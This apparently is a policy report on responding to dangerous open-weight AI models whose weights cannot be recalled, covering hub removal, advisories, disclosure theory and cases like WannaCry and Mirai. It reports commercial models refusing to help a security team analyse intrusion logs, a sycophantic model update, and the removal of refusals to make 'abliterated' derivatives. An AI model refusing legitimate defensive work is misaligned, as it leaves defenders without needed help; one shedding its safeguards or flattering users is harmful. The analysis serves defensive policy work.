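# Responding to a dangerous AI model after its weights are public

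## What can still be done when a model cannot be recalled

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download, run and modify such a model without the developer's help or knowledge. Developers have good reasons to publish weights. Outside researchers can examine the model, a hospital can run it without sending patient records to another company, and small firms can build products on it. But after publication, the developer can no longer recall the model. If it later turns out to be dangerous, the developer, the websites that distribute it, the companies that run it for customers, and governments can still take a few measures. These are weaker than a recall because they cannot retrieve the copies, and researchers have only begun to study how well they work.

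### How a model spreads

A set of weights is an ordinary computer file. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the company's two open-weight models has about 117 billion parameters (another word for weights), takes up 60.8 GiB and runs on one data-centre graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. The smaller one needs as little as 16 GB, which many laptops have. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is near the top of the size range, with 753 billion parameters and a size of 1.51 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). A file that size fits on an inexpensive external drive, but running the model takes several expensive processors, so many more people can keep a copy of a large model than can use one.

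Most people get the model file from a hub, a website that stores and distributes such files, such as Hugging Face, Civitai or ModelScope. People without the hardware to run it can use a hosting company, which runs the model on its own machines and sells access. One day after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, Willison could choose among nine such companies.

Users also modify the models they download. Many of these modified copies, called derivatives, are harmless, such as versions adapted to a language the developer neglected. Unrestricted derivatives are altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests, and hubs often label them "abliterated" or "uncensored". In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, said that every open-weight model has an abliterated version.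 A search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face returned more than 8,000 models, which shows that the practice is common but does not prove that it is universal.

Removing a model's safeguards takes some skill, but only one person has to do it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, sorts the people who might misuse a model into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources like those of the original developer. A professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model, which ordinary users can then run without changing it themselves.

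### Why recall fails

A developer cannot recall a released model, because that would mean getting back or disabling every copy, and nothing ties a copy to the developer. A downloaded model runs without contacting anyone, the developer has no list of who holds it, and any holder can upload it again under another name. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, there is no way to carry out a "wholesale rollback of all existing copies". For the same reason, the developer cannot repair copies remotely. A developer can ship a filter for harmful requests with an open-weight model, but anyone who has the model can trivially switch the filter off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The developer can also publish a corrected version,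 but it reaches only the people who choose to install it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the inability to withdraw access and the inability to monitor use among five distinctive properties of open-weight models. Together, these two mean that a developer may not even learn where its model is causing harm.

### Two models withdrawn, two beyond reach

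OpenAI has released both models it can recall and models it cannot. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because every user reached the model through OpenAI's servers, the company was able to withdraw the faulty version within a week of its release.

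In August of the same year, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. It acknowledged at the start of the model card that a determined attacker could modify the model "without the possibility for OpenAI to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access". Casper and colleagues, who compare the two cases, put downloads from Hugging Face at over 3 million a month. Their comparison is about the power to reverse a release, since OpenAI had found no danger that called for reversing this one. A developer that cannot correct a mistake after release has to test for danger beforehand. Before publication, OpenAI's staff trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to be as harmful as they could make them in biology, chemistry and hacking, and its safety advisers concluded that even these stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability.

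In June 2026 the US government used its power to withdraw a closed model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

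According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the repair was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches requests and blocks dangerous ones. By Anthropic's own figures, it stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 came back the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites the Commerce Secretary's confirmation. Anthropic never accepted that the finding justified a recall, and it reported that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, so the episode is poor evidence that Fable 5 was dangerous. It is still good evidence that a closed model can be withdrawn within hours and returned with a repair that every user receives.

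The day after the order, Z.ai gave its paying subscribers access to GLM-5.2, and on 16 June it published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, quotes the model card's promise of "no regional limits". Z.ai could have withdrawn GLM-5.2 during those three days, much as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, but once the weights were public neither Z.ai nor any government could. The newsletter article *Investor and Informant* drew the same contrast at the time, stating that no government order can withdraw a model with public weights. An order could still bind hubs and hosting companies inside a government's jurisdiction, which would make GLM-5.2 harder to get, and harder to run for people without their own machines.

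### Three ways a released model turns out dangerous

"Dangerous" covers three different discoveries, and the same response can suit one and fail for another.

The model may have a capability that helps attackers, such as finding flaws in software or giving competent advice on making a weapon. People can discover this long after release, because someone devises a new use or removes the refusals, even though the original file stays the same. The harm falls on third parties, and the people who cause it want the model for that capability, so they will ignore a request to delete it.

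The model may have learned illegal or harmful content in training. The gravest case is an image generator trained on pictures that included child sexual abuse. The victims are the people in the pictures. Some users don't know what the training data contained and would gladly switch to a clean model, while others seek the model out for what it can produce. Derivatives can create the same harm even if the original training data were clean. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

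The file may also contain malicious code. Some model file formats can carry instructions that run as soon as a user loads the model, so a stranger's upload can infect a computer just as an e-mail attachment can. The person who downloads the file is the victim, and so has good reason to heed a warning. Users have a similar reason to heed warnings about a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a derivative and that a particular input triggers.

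A public warning about malicious code reaches people who want to follow it, but a warning about a dangerous capability reaches both defenders and attackers, some of whom may not have known about it. The risk of leading people to a danger they would otherwise have missed is called the attention hazard.

### The available responses

Tse and colleagues divide models into green, yellow and red zones of risk. They write that if a model moves into the red zone after its weights are public, mitigation must shift to "ecosystem-level responses", meaning measures that involve many parties besides the developer.

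| Response | Who can do it | What it is meant to change | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub removal: deleting, disabling or restricting the model's page | Hubs; the developer or uploader, for its own pages | How easily people find and download the model | Copies on private machines and other hubs; derivatives under other names |
| Limits at hosting companies | Hosting companies, by choice or under a government's order | Use by people who cannot run the model themselves | Anyone with sufficient hardware, or with an account at a laxer host |
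| Advisory: a published warning, with or without advice on defence | Governments, laboratories, researchers | What users and defenders know, and so what they do | The model and its availability; attackers may learn from the warning too |
| Private notice to defenders | The developer, or whoever discovered the danger | How early defenders start their repairs | Defenders whom nobody told; attackers who make the discovery themselves |
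| Safer successor: a replacement model | Usually the developer | Which model ordinary users choose | Users who prefer the old model, attackers among them |
| Targeted countermeasure: a defence against what this model, or this class of models, can do | Software makers, security firms, operators of the systems at risk | Whether an attack with the model succeeds | The spread of the model; targets that do not adopt the defence |

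The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removing a model from a hub as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated actors can still obtain the model if someone has stored or re-uploaded it. Limits set by hosting companies are most effective for the largest models, because few people can run those at home. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight release, lists identity controls, rate limits and monitoring among these companies' tools. It also recommends that companies check whether the tools work by measuring, for example, how often banned customers return under new accounts and how many move to a substitute service.

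How much a private notice helps depends on who receives it. Mindgard told Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi, that it had bypassed the safeguards of one version, and had received no answer by the time of the CBS News report. Even if Moonshot had responded promptly, it could have protected only future downloads and its own service. Defenders, who maintain the software or guard the systems an attacker would target, can act on a notice whatever the developer does. Some developers also give defenders the model itself before others have it, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and Z.ai later did with GLM-5.3.

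Early access of this kind is meant to give defenders a head start, which is the time between their learning of a capability and its arrival in an open-weight model. The number of days is a poor measure of that head start, because extra time protects no one unless defenders use it to make repairs. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* therefore ties a defender-first release to milestones such as tested patches and protected assets.

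The responses can also interfere with one another. An advisory that names the model partly undoes the effect of quietly removing it from a hub, and an advisory published before the people notified privately have made repairs lets attackers act first. The purpose of a response plan is to decide in advance the order of the responses and who can authorize them.

### Four measures of success

Whether a response "worked" depends on what an observer counts. Four quantities matter, and they lie at different distances from the harm.

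Ease of finding the model refers to how little effort it takes to get a working copy. An observer can estimate it by searching the hubs and counting copies and derivatives. Of the four measures, it is the easiest to take and the least directly related to harm.

The number of new users is how many people start using the model in a given period. It is usually estimated from download counts, which are imprecise. For example, the 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b do not represent 3 million people, because one company's automated systems may download the same file thousands of times, and the hub does not record copies that people share directly with each other.

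A targeted countermeasure should lower attackers' success rate, the share of attempted attacks with the model that achieve their aim, even if the model stays on every hub. Experimenters can measure this rate in a laboratory by running the same attacks with and without the defence. It is much harder to measure outside the laboratory because failed attempts often go unrecorded.

Victims' exposure is how many people or systems a harmful use can still reach, and for how long. For example, a model that exploits a software flaw can still reach any machine that lacks the patch, and a file with malicious code can still reach any computer on which somebody might load it.

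A response can do well on one measure and achieve nothing on another. Suppose 1,000 people a month would have obtained a model, and ten of them could mount a serious attack with it. If removing the model from a hub turns away 900 of the thousand, new users fall by 90 percent. The download count is the same whether or not the ten are among those turned away. If they are, the removal has prevented nearly all of the harm, but if they are among the 100 who keep looking, the number of serious attackers has not changed and every unpatched machine is as exposed as before.

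## What theory predicts about warnings and delay

Philosophers, computer security researchers and economists have studied how to warn defenders without helping attackers, some of them long before open-weight AI models existed. They have identified the quantities that determine whether a warning does more good than harm, and explained why a month of preparation before a model's release is more useful than a month afterwards.

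### How true information can cause harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, from which a capable reader can work out the rest. An attention hazard can exist even when the idea and the data are already public, because an attacker has to search through countless ways to do harm, and pointing out an especially effective one shortens the search.

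An advisory about an open-weight model mainly creates an attention hazard, because it points attackers to weights that are already public. Model hubs hold far more models than any attacker could test. If an advisory identifies one that can break into a common type of hospital server, attackers no longer need to find it by testing. The same detail makes the advisory more useful to hospitals, so the risk is hard to remove without losing the benefit. Bostrom argued more generally that the better defenders identify their worst weaknesses, the more their conclusions would help an adversary.

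Keeping quiet also carries risks. An adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a book he considered dull that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A hub that deletes a popular model without explanation might provoke the same curiosity. Bostrom also held that the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as though it did not exist, because ignorance also has dangers. His essay lists possible harms without estimating how common they are, so it explains how a warning could backfire but gives no reason to expect that most warnings do.

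### The dispute over software flaws

People who find software flaws face a similar choice and have long disagreed about whom to tell. Supporters of full disclosure would publish a flaw at once, arguing that attackers will find it anyway, that defenders cannot prepare for an attack they have never heard of, and that secrecy is weak protection. Supporters of non-disclosure would keep most flaws private. Eric Rescorla's research gave them some support. He found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws makes software substantially better, and if it doesn't, publishing them exposes users to attack for little benefit.

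Most of the industry adopted coordinated disclosure as a compromise. The finder tells the software's maker privately and publishes after a deadline, usually 90 days with a possible extension of 30. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) traces the reasoning to a model by Arora, Telang and Xu. A very short deadline leaves the maker no time to write a patch, while a maker with no deadline has little reason to hurry, so the best deadline lies in between.

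The compromise works only if attackers don't already know about the flaw and the maker finishes the patch before someone else rediscovers it. Users also need time to install the patch before attackers learn from it, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program, which often reveals the flaw. Landolt and colleagues argue that AI is making all of these conditions harder to meet. AI agents can rediscover flaws cheaply, and the time needed to turn a patch into a working attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

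Another cited result, from Canann, is that disclosure improves overall welfare only if attackers would strike anyway and enough users install the patch. By that reasoning, the case for secrecy is weaker when flaws are easy to find, because silence no longer prevents the attack. Private notice also provides less extra time in that case.

AI developers borrowed the language of this dispute in 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 and described the staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model to show that withholding it was futile. One of them objected that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought that both sides relied too heavily on the comparison with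 software security. Disclosure often favours defenders in software because a maker can write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Other fields lack such a remedy. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace the whole system of locks.

The comparison is even weaker for a model whose weights are public, because no patch reaches every copy. Defenders instead have to protect whatever the model can be used against. They can patch software if the model finds flaws in it, but they can do much less with a warning that the model helps people make a virus that has no vaccine, or that it produces sexual images of real people.

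### Weighing a warning

The choice to warn comes down to a comparison of two products:

Benefit = defenders who act × loss avoided per defender

Cost = attackers attracted × chance of success × harm per successful attack

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory discovers that a released model can break into a widely used type of server. If it publishes an advisory, 2,000 organisations will strengthen their servers, and each will avoid an expected loss of $50,000, for a total of $100 million. The advisory will also attract 40 attackers who would otherwise have missed the model. Each has a 5 percent chance of success, and a successful attack does $20 million of harm, so the expected harm is $40 million. The advisory is worth publishing because its expected net benefit is $60 million.

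Each additional attacker costs $1 million in expectation (5 percent of $20 million), so the warning breaks even at 100 additional attackers. Nobody can count future attackers precisely, but the laboratory only has to judge whether the number is likely to be above or below 100. The threshold depends heavily on the severity of an attack. If a successful attack did $2 billion of harm, each additional attacker would cost $100 million in expectation, and just one would cancel the warning's whole benefit.

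Both products should include only people whose behaviour the warning changes. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual possession" for knowledge that someone would have acquired anyway. An intelligence agency that has already tested the model learns nothing from the advisory, and neither does a bank that has already strengthened its servers. An attacker with no technical ability may learn of the danger but be unable to exploit it. The warning most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use the information but unable to discover it themselves. Unrestricted derivatives enlarge this group by lowering the skill that an attack requires.

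The terms also affect one another. When 2,000 organisations strengthen their servers, the attackers' chance of success should fall. If it fell from 5 to 3 percent, the expected cost in the example would drop from $40 million to $24 million. An advisory with a tested fix can therefore both raise the benefit and lower the cost. If no fix exists, an advisory describing the danger has little benefit to offset whatever cost it creates.

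### Telling fewer people, or telling them less

Whoever issues a warning can limit its audience or its detail. The table below continues the invented case, with the chance of success held at 5 percent.

| Choice | Organisations protected | Loss avoided | Attackers attracted | Expected harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public advisory that names the model | 2,000 | $100 million | 40 | $40 million | $60 million |
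| Private notice to 200 organisations | 200 | $10 million | 2, through a leak | $2 million | $8 million |
| Private notice to the server software's maker, whose automatic update reaches 1,500 organisations | 1,500 | $75 million | 2, through a leak | $2 million | $73 million |
| Public advisory that names the capability but not the model | 1,400 | $70 million | 10 | $10 million | $60 million |

A private notice attracts few attackers in either version, so its value depends on how many systems the recipients can protect. Telling 200 organisations protects only those 200, while telling the one company that can update everybody's software does better than the public advisory. Where no such company exists, because each organisation built its own system or because people have to change their habits, a private notice cannot replace a public one. A public advisory can also follow a private notice,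 going out once the maker has distributed its update to the 1,500 and only the remaining 500 still need to act.

An advisory that names only the capability might state that open-weight models can now break into this type of server, without saying which model. Fewer organisations act on such a warning, because some doubt a claim they cannot check and others want to test their defences against the actual model. It also helps fewer attackers, since they have to work out which model is meant. In the example, these two effects happen to cancel out. In practice, leaving out the name gives little protection when only one or two open-weight models are strong enough, because an attacker can try each one. When the danger is malicious code in a particular file, leaving out the name makes the warning useless, because users need the name to avoid the file.

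### The adaptation buffer

A warning issued before a capability reaches any open-weight model avoids much of this conflict, because attackers who read it cannot yet obtain the tool. The policy researcher Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare for it. The term is broader than the defenders' head start because it covers anything society might do to prepare. The buffer begins when someone can clearly forecast the capability and ends when it is widely available.

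The buffer before others can train an equally capable model eventually ends even if no developer publishes weights, because training becomes cheaper. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report that training a program to sort images with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. As chips and algorithms improve, more people can afford to train a model of a given ability, which they call the access effect. The largest developers reach each new capability first, and Pilz and colleagues call the time before others follow a critical period. Publishing the weights ends that period at once, since nobody has to repeat the training.

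Toner therefore considers it futile to try to keep a fixed level of capability out of circulation indefinitely. She thinks developers could lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases for a while, and researchers could lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, for instance by testing how much a new model helps novices with dangerous biology. She acknowledges that the buffer may still be too short, or the necessary changes too difficult. The buffer for hacking, for example, would be zero if someone invented a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at it.

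People could use the time for much more than patching. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm that AI causes while taking as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. Everyone who responds to a released model has to take both as given. The paper divides adaptation measures by when they take effect. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive, for example through criminal penalties. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, for example by training staff to recognise fraudulent e-mails. Remedy limits the damage after an attack has succeeded. For a power grid, this could mean spare equipment and a plan for rapid repair. An operator who missed the buffer can still invest in remedy, because spare equipment is useful however the attacker got in.

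### How much a head start protects

A simple formula shows why the same head start can protect almost everyone or nobody. Let *L* be the head start in days, *D* the number of days defenders need to find the flaws and write the fixes, and *h* the number of days in which half of the remaining systems install them. When the open-weight model arrives, the share of systems still exposed is

2^(−(*L* − *D*)/*h*)

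During the first *D* days there is nothing to install, so every system stays exposed. Over the remaining *L* − *D* days, the exposed share halves every *h* days. With a head start of 120 days, 45 days to write the fixes and a halving time of 30 days, 75 days remain for installing them. That allows two and a half halvings, which leaves about 18 percent of systems exposed when the model arrives. If the model arrives before the fixes are ready, the formula no longer applies and the share is 100 percent.

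A head start of 120 days is near the short end of recent estimates. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Extending the head start by 30 days, or writing the fixes 30 days sooner, would halve the exposed share to 9 percent. Halving the installation time to 15 days would instead cut the share to 3 percent.

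People often discover a danger only after the weights are public, when the head start is zero. At the same repair speeds, the exposed share still takes 120 days to fall to 18 percent, but attackers have the model throughout. The average system would be open to attack for about 88 days after the discovery, compared with about 8 days after the model's arrival if there were a 120-day head start. Since nobody can change *L* once the weights are out, responders can only shorten *D* and *h*. A private notice to software makers mainly shortens *D*, and a public advisory urging people to install a finished patch shortens *h*.

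The formula understates the risk in several ways. It assumes that every system eventually gets the fix, but some owners never install updates and some devices no longer receive them. If 10 percent of systems are never patched, the exposed share in the example rises from 18 to 26 percent, and no head start can bring it below 10 percent. The halving time is also unlikely to stay constant, because careful owners update first, leaving the slower ones. A capable model may reveal hundreds of flaws, each with its own *D*. Finally, the formula counts every system equally, although an unpatched water plant matters more than an unpatched home printer.

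The share of systems still exposed depends heavily on the shape of the installation curve. Landolt and colleagues start from an average repair time of about 63 days, a figure from the security company Edgescan. They assume that systems install the patch at a steady rate and all have it after 63 days. Half therefore have it after about 31 days, close to the 30 used above. But 75 days after the patch appears, no systems are exposed under their assumption, whereas 18 percent are if the exposed share halves every 30 days. Their assumption is more optimistic, because if the average repair takes 63 days, some repairs must take longer. If installation followed the halving pattern with an average of 63 days, the halving time would be about 44 days, and 30 percent of systems would still be exposed after 75 days.

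Landolt and colleagues use that curve in a game about defender-first release, in which a developer chooses how many weeks defenders have a new model before attackers get it. Each week, each side attempts one step. Defenders have to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it. Attackers only have to find the flaw and build a working attack, or derive one from the patch. When both sides had the same model, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 with OpenAI's GPT-4o to 0.34 with Anthropic's much stronger Claude Mythos Preview, and defenders' welfare barely changed. When defenders had Mythos Preview and attackers had only its predecessor, the frequency fell to 0.26.

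These figures are weak forecasts because the weekly success rates came from five simulated experts, all run on a single language model, GPT-5.1. The structure of the game is more credible, because defenders really do have more steps to complete. In the game, the speed of writing and testing patches most affected whether attacks succeeded, which suggests that responders who have lost their head start should put money and staff into those two steps.

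### Whom delay holds back

Many attackers don't have to wait for an open-weight release, although the argument so far has assumed they do. They can steal a closed model, buy access through an intermediary, or use a comparable model from another country. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* therefore compares release policies mainly by how long a group needs to obtain an adequate substitute while the developer withholds the weights.

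The calculation distinguishes three groups. Sophisticated attackers actively look for substitutes, opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get, and many separate organisations and volunteers defend systems. It assumes that each group's chance of finding a substitute stays constant over time, that the groups search independently, and that a substitute is either adequate or useless. In the baseline case, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and defenders take about 1.43. These numbers are illustrative, not estimated from data.

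The main result is that withholding the weights gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access over defenders if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster. At the baseline rates, about 61 percent of sophisticated attackers would have a substitute after one year, compared with 50 percent of defenders. Publishing the weights at that point would bring the capability to the other 39 percent of sophisticated attackers, the other half of the defenders, and nearly all of the opportunistic attackers, few of whom would have found a substitute. Delay therefore holds back the people with the fewest alternatives, including casual criminals, small hospitals and volunteer programmers.

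The result reverses if defenders have better access. In one of the paper's examples, defenders find substitutes so much faster that publication adds 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders. Whether a developer should publish also depends on how much harm attackers cause and how much protection defenders provide.

The author compared whole policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent of them, a defender-first period followed by publication in 31.3 percent, permanent control in 18.3 percent and publication with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. These shares are not probabilities. Permanent control's share ranged from 7.7 to 32.3 percent when the author narrowed or widened the range of assumptions. The ranking also depended at least as much on the assumed benefits of open access as on how fast attackers found substitutes.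 The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying what a developer needs to find out than for choosing a policy.

The analysis of the defender-first period is more directly useful. The period creates a real head start only if defenders put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let *m* be the rate per year at which defenders deploy protection, *s* the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and *T* the length of the period in years. The chance that defenders finish first is

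*m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *s*)*T*))

If defenders need two years on average (*m* = 0.5) and attackers three months (*s* = 4), a one-year delay succeeds 11 percent of the time. Extending the delay forever would hardly help, because the chance of success can never exceed one in nine at these rates. Faster deployment would raise that limit. At the baseline rates, where defenders need about five months and attackers about a year, a one-year delay succeeds about 70 percent of the time.

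### After the weights are public

The calculation covers decisions made before publication, but much of its logic also applies afterwards. Nobody can recall published weights, which is a reason not to release them, but after release this is true whatever anyone does, so it should not influence the choice of response. Responders can assume that sophisticated attackers have a copy. The closest case in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* is a hostile state that already has an adequate substitute for the model. In that case, restricting the model does not change the state's capability, and is worthwhile only if the misuse and lasting losses it prevents elsewhere outweigh the protection and other benefits it takes away.

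The same test applies to hub removal and limits at hosting companies, because these measures can block defenders who depend on open weights and have no alternative, as well as casual attackers. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's security team asked commercial AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. The models refused, apparently because the records contained genuine attack commands, so the team finished the work with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Deleting a hub page blocks everyone, including a team like this one, but a hosting company can use its identity checks to admit known defenders.

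Hosting limits delay attackers most when the model is very large, like Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot published its weights in July 2026 and recommends running it on at least 64 specialised processors. An attacker without such equipment must rent access, wait for a smaller derivative or find another model. Each option takes time, which defenders can use for repairs.

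The developer must decide again whether to delay release when it builds its next model. If the released model already gives attackers a capability, withholding a successor that is no better at it protects almost nobody and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. If the successor can do something that no open-weight model can, a new adaptation buffer has begun, and the developer can still decide how long it lasts.

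## Case histories of leaked exploits and attack tools

Long before open-weight models existed, people in computer security dealt with harmful files that nobody could take back. Some of these files are exploits, pieces of code that use a flaw in a program to break into a computer. Others are complete tools for running an attack. Three cases left enough evidence to test the theory: an exploit that leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the published source code of a program that hijacked household devices, and pirated copies of a commercial security-testing tool.

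### EternalBlue and WannaCry

On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for several flaws in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. According to Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017), the worst of them could let an attacker run programs on a computer by sending it specially crafted messages. The NSA had developed an exploit called EternalBlue for this flaw, Tech Monitor reports. On 14 April a group known as the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue along with many other attack tools.

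Microsoft responded almost at once with *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017), which lists the leaked exploits by name. Updates had already fixed most of them, including EternalBlue, and the remaining three did not work on any version of Windows that Microsoft still supported. In CISA's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017), the US government directed administrators to Microsoft's findings and reminded them that unsupported software was particularly at risk. These warnings were unlikely to draw attackers' attention to anything new, because attackers already had the code, and defenders learned from them that a fix was available.

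After the patch, defenders had 31 days before the leak and 59 days before the first mass attack. On 12 May a program called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to spread between computers, locking each one and demanding a ransom. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog on the attack's effects in England's National Health Service (NHS). WannaCry locked staff out of devices at 34 of the 236 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services, and at 595 family doctors' practices. Another 46 trusts were disrupted without being infected. Some had shut down their own e-mail and other systems because no central advice reached them in time. NHS England estimated that patients lost about 19,000 appointments because of the attack.

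Most of the victims could have installed the patch. The security ratings firm BitSight analyzed 160,000 infected computers and found that 67 percent ran Windows 7 without the latest updates (The Washington Times, 2017). Most of the infected NHS devices were also unpatched Windows 7 machines.

Owners of older systems did not have the option of installing the patch in March. Microsoft had stopped issuing general updates for Windows XP, which still ran on about 5 percent of NHS equipment, including some MRI scanners that hospitals could not update themselves. On the day of the attack, Microsoft released the patch for Windows XP, Windows 8 and Windows Server 2003, a step that its *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017) calls "highly unusual". Microsoft could have protected these machines in March, but released the patch for them only after the worm had reached them.

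### Why two warnings were not enough

On 17 March and again on 28 April, NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national computer systems, had told trusts to install the patch. It had no formal way to check whether they had done so and no power to make them. It had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. On 12 May the NHS demanded that every provider confirm by midnight that it had installed the patch or repaired the damage. By Sunday evening 44 percent of family doctors' practices had the necessary patches, though some may have installed them earlier. The attack was also a strong reason to act, so it is unclear from this figure how much the demand contributed.

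WannaCry stopped locking computers because a security researcher registered a web domain, not because of patching. The program tried to contact this domain and went ahead only if it got no answer, so after the researcher registered it on the evening of 12 May, WannaCry no longer locked the computers it infected. Of the 34 trusts locked out of devices, 29 were in two regions of England. NHS England believes these regions suffered more because the worm reached them earlier in the day, before the researcher acted.

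The domain protected only against versions of the worm that checked it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Microsoft Released Guidance for WannaCrypt* relayed reports of a second version without the check and urged readers to install the patch regardless. In June another worm, NotPetya, also used EternalBlue to spread, and registering WannaCry's domain did nothing to stop it.

Many machines remained unpatched after this publicity. Shodan is a search engine that catalogues devices connected to the internet. Its *Analyzing Post-WannaCry SMB Exposure* found 2.3 million Windows file-sharing services reachable from the internet about a month after WannaCry, of which 91,081, or about 4 percent, still had the flaw. That count leaves out computers inside office networks, where a worm can also spread. A year after the attack, the antivirus company Avast told Tech Monitor that 29 percent of computers worldwide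 still had the flaw. Avast sells protection against such attacks, and its figure may describe its own customers better than the world's computers. Five years after the attack, an analyst at the SANS Internet Storm Center estimated that thousands of systems exposed to the internet still had the flaw.

These figures fit poorly with the assumption that the exposed share halves at a steady rate. With a halving time of 30 days, about 26 percent of computers would have lacked the patch when WannaCry struck, and fewer than one in 10,000 a year later. Even if Avast's estimate was ten times too high, the real share a year later was far above one in 10,000.

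Shodan's counts also suggest that an actual attack prompts more repairs than a warning. The Shadow Brokers' release included DoublePulsar, a program that gives an attacker a hidden way back into a computer. Shodan at first found it on about 100,000 services. The number fell slowly during a month of warnings, then dropped sharply after WannaCry appeared, and a month later it was 16,206. Owners may have cleaned their machines because of the news, or the ransomware may have knocked some of them offline.

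### Mirai and the published source code

Mirai's creator gave away a complete attack program for others to copy and change, so this case is closer to the release of an open-weight model. Mirai took over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying common factory-set passwords. It then used the devices as a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, to flood websites with traffic until they failed. Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked it from August 2016 to February 2017 in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*. Mirai infected about 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours, and in September 2016 it hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with one of the largest floods then on record.

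Mirai's source code appeared on a hackers' forum on 30 September. Antonakakis and colleagues later identified 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with one another, so there were probably many separate operators. Three weeks after the code appeared, one of the new botnets attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and made Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter hard to reach. Mirai operators launched more than 15,000 attacks in the five months from late September.

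The new operators did not need to improve the program. The botnet that attacked Dyn was the largest by the researchers' measure of traffic, yet they found no sign that its operator had developed the code over time. Another operator, who kept adding passwords, ranked only 19th of 33. By 2018, according to Avast's *Hacker creates seven new variants of the Mirai botnet*, inexperienced hackers were making small changes to the original code and sometimes renting out the resulting botnets. Avast examined seven variants that one person had published and found them little different from the original. Someone who downloads an unrestricted derivative of an AI model similarly benefits from work they could not have done themselves.

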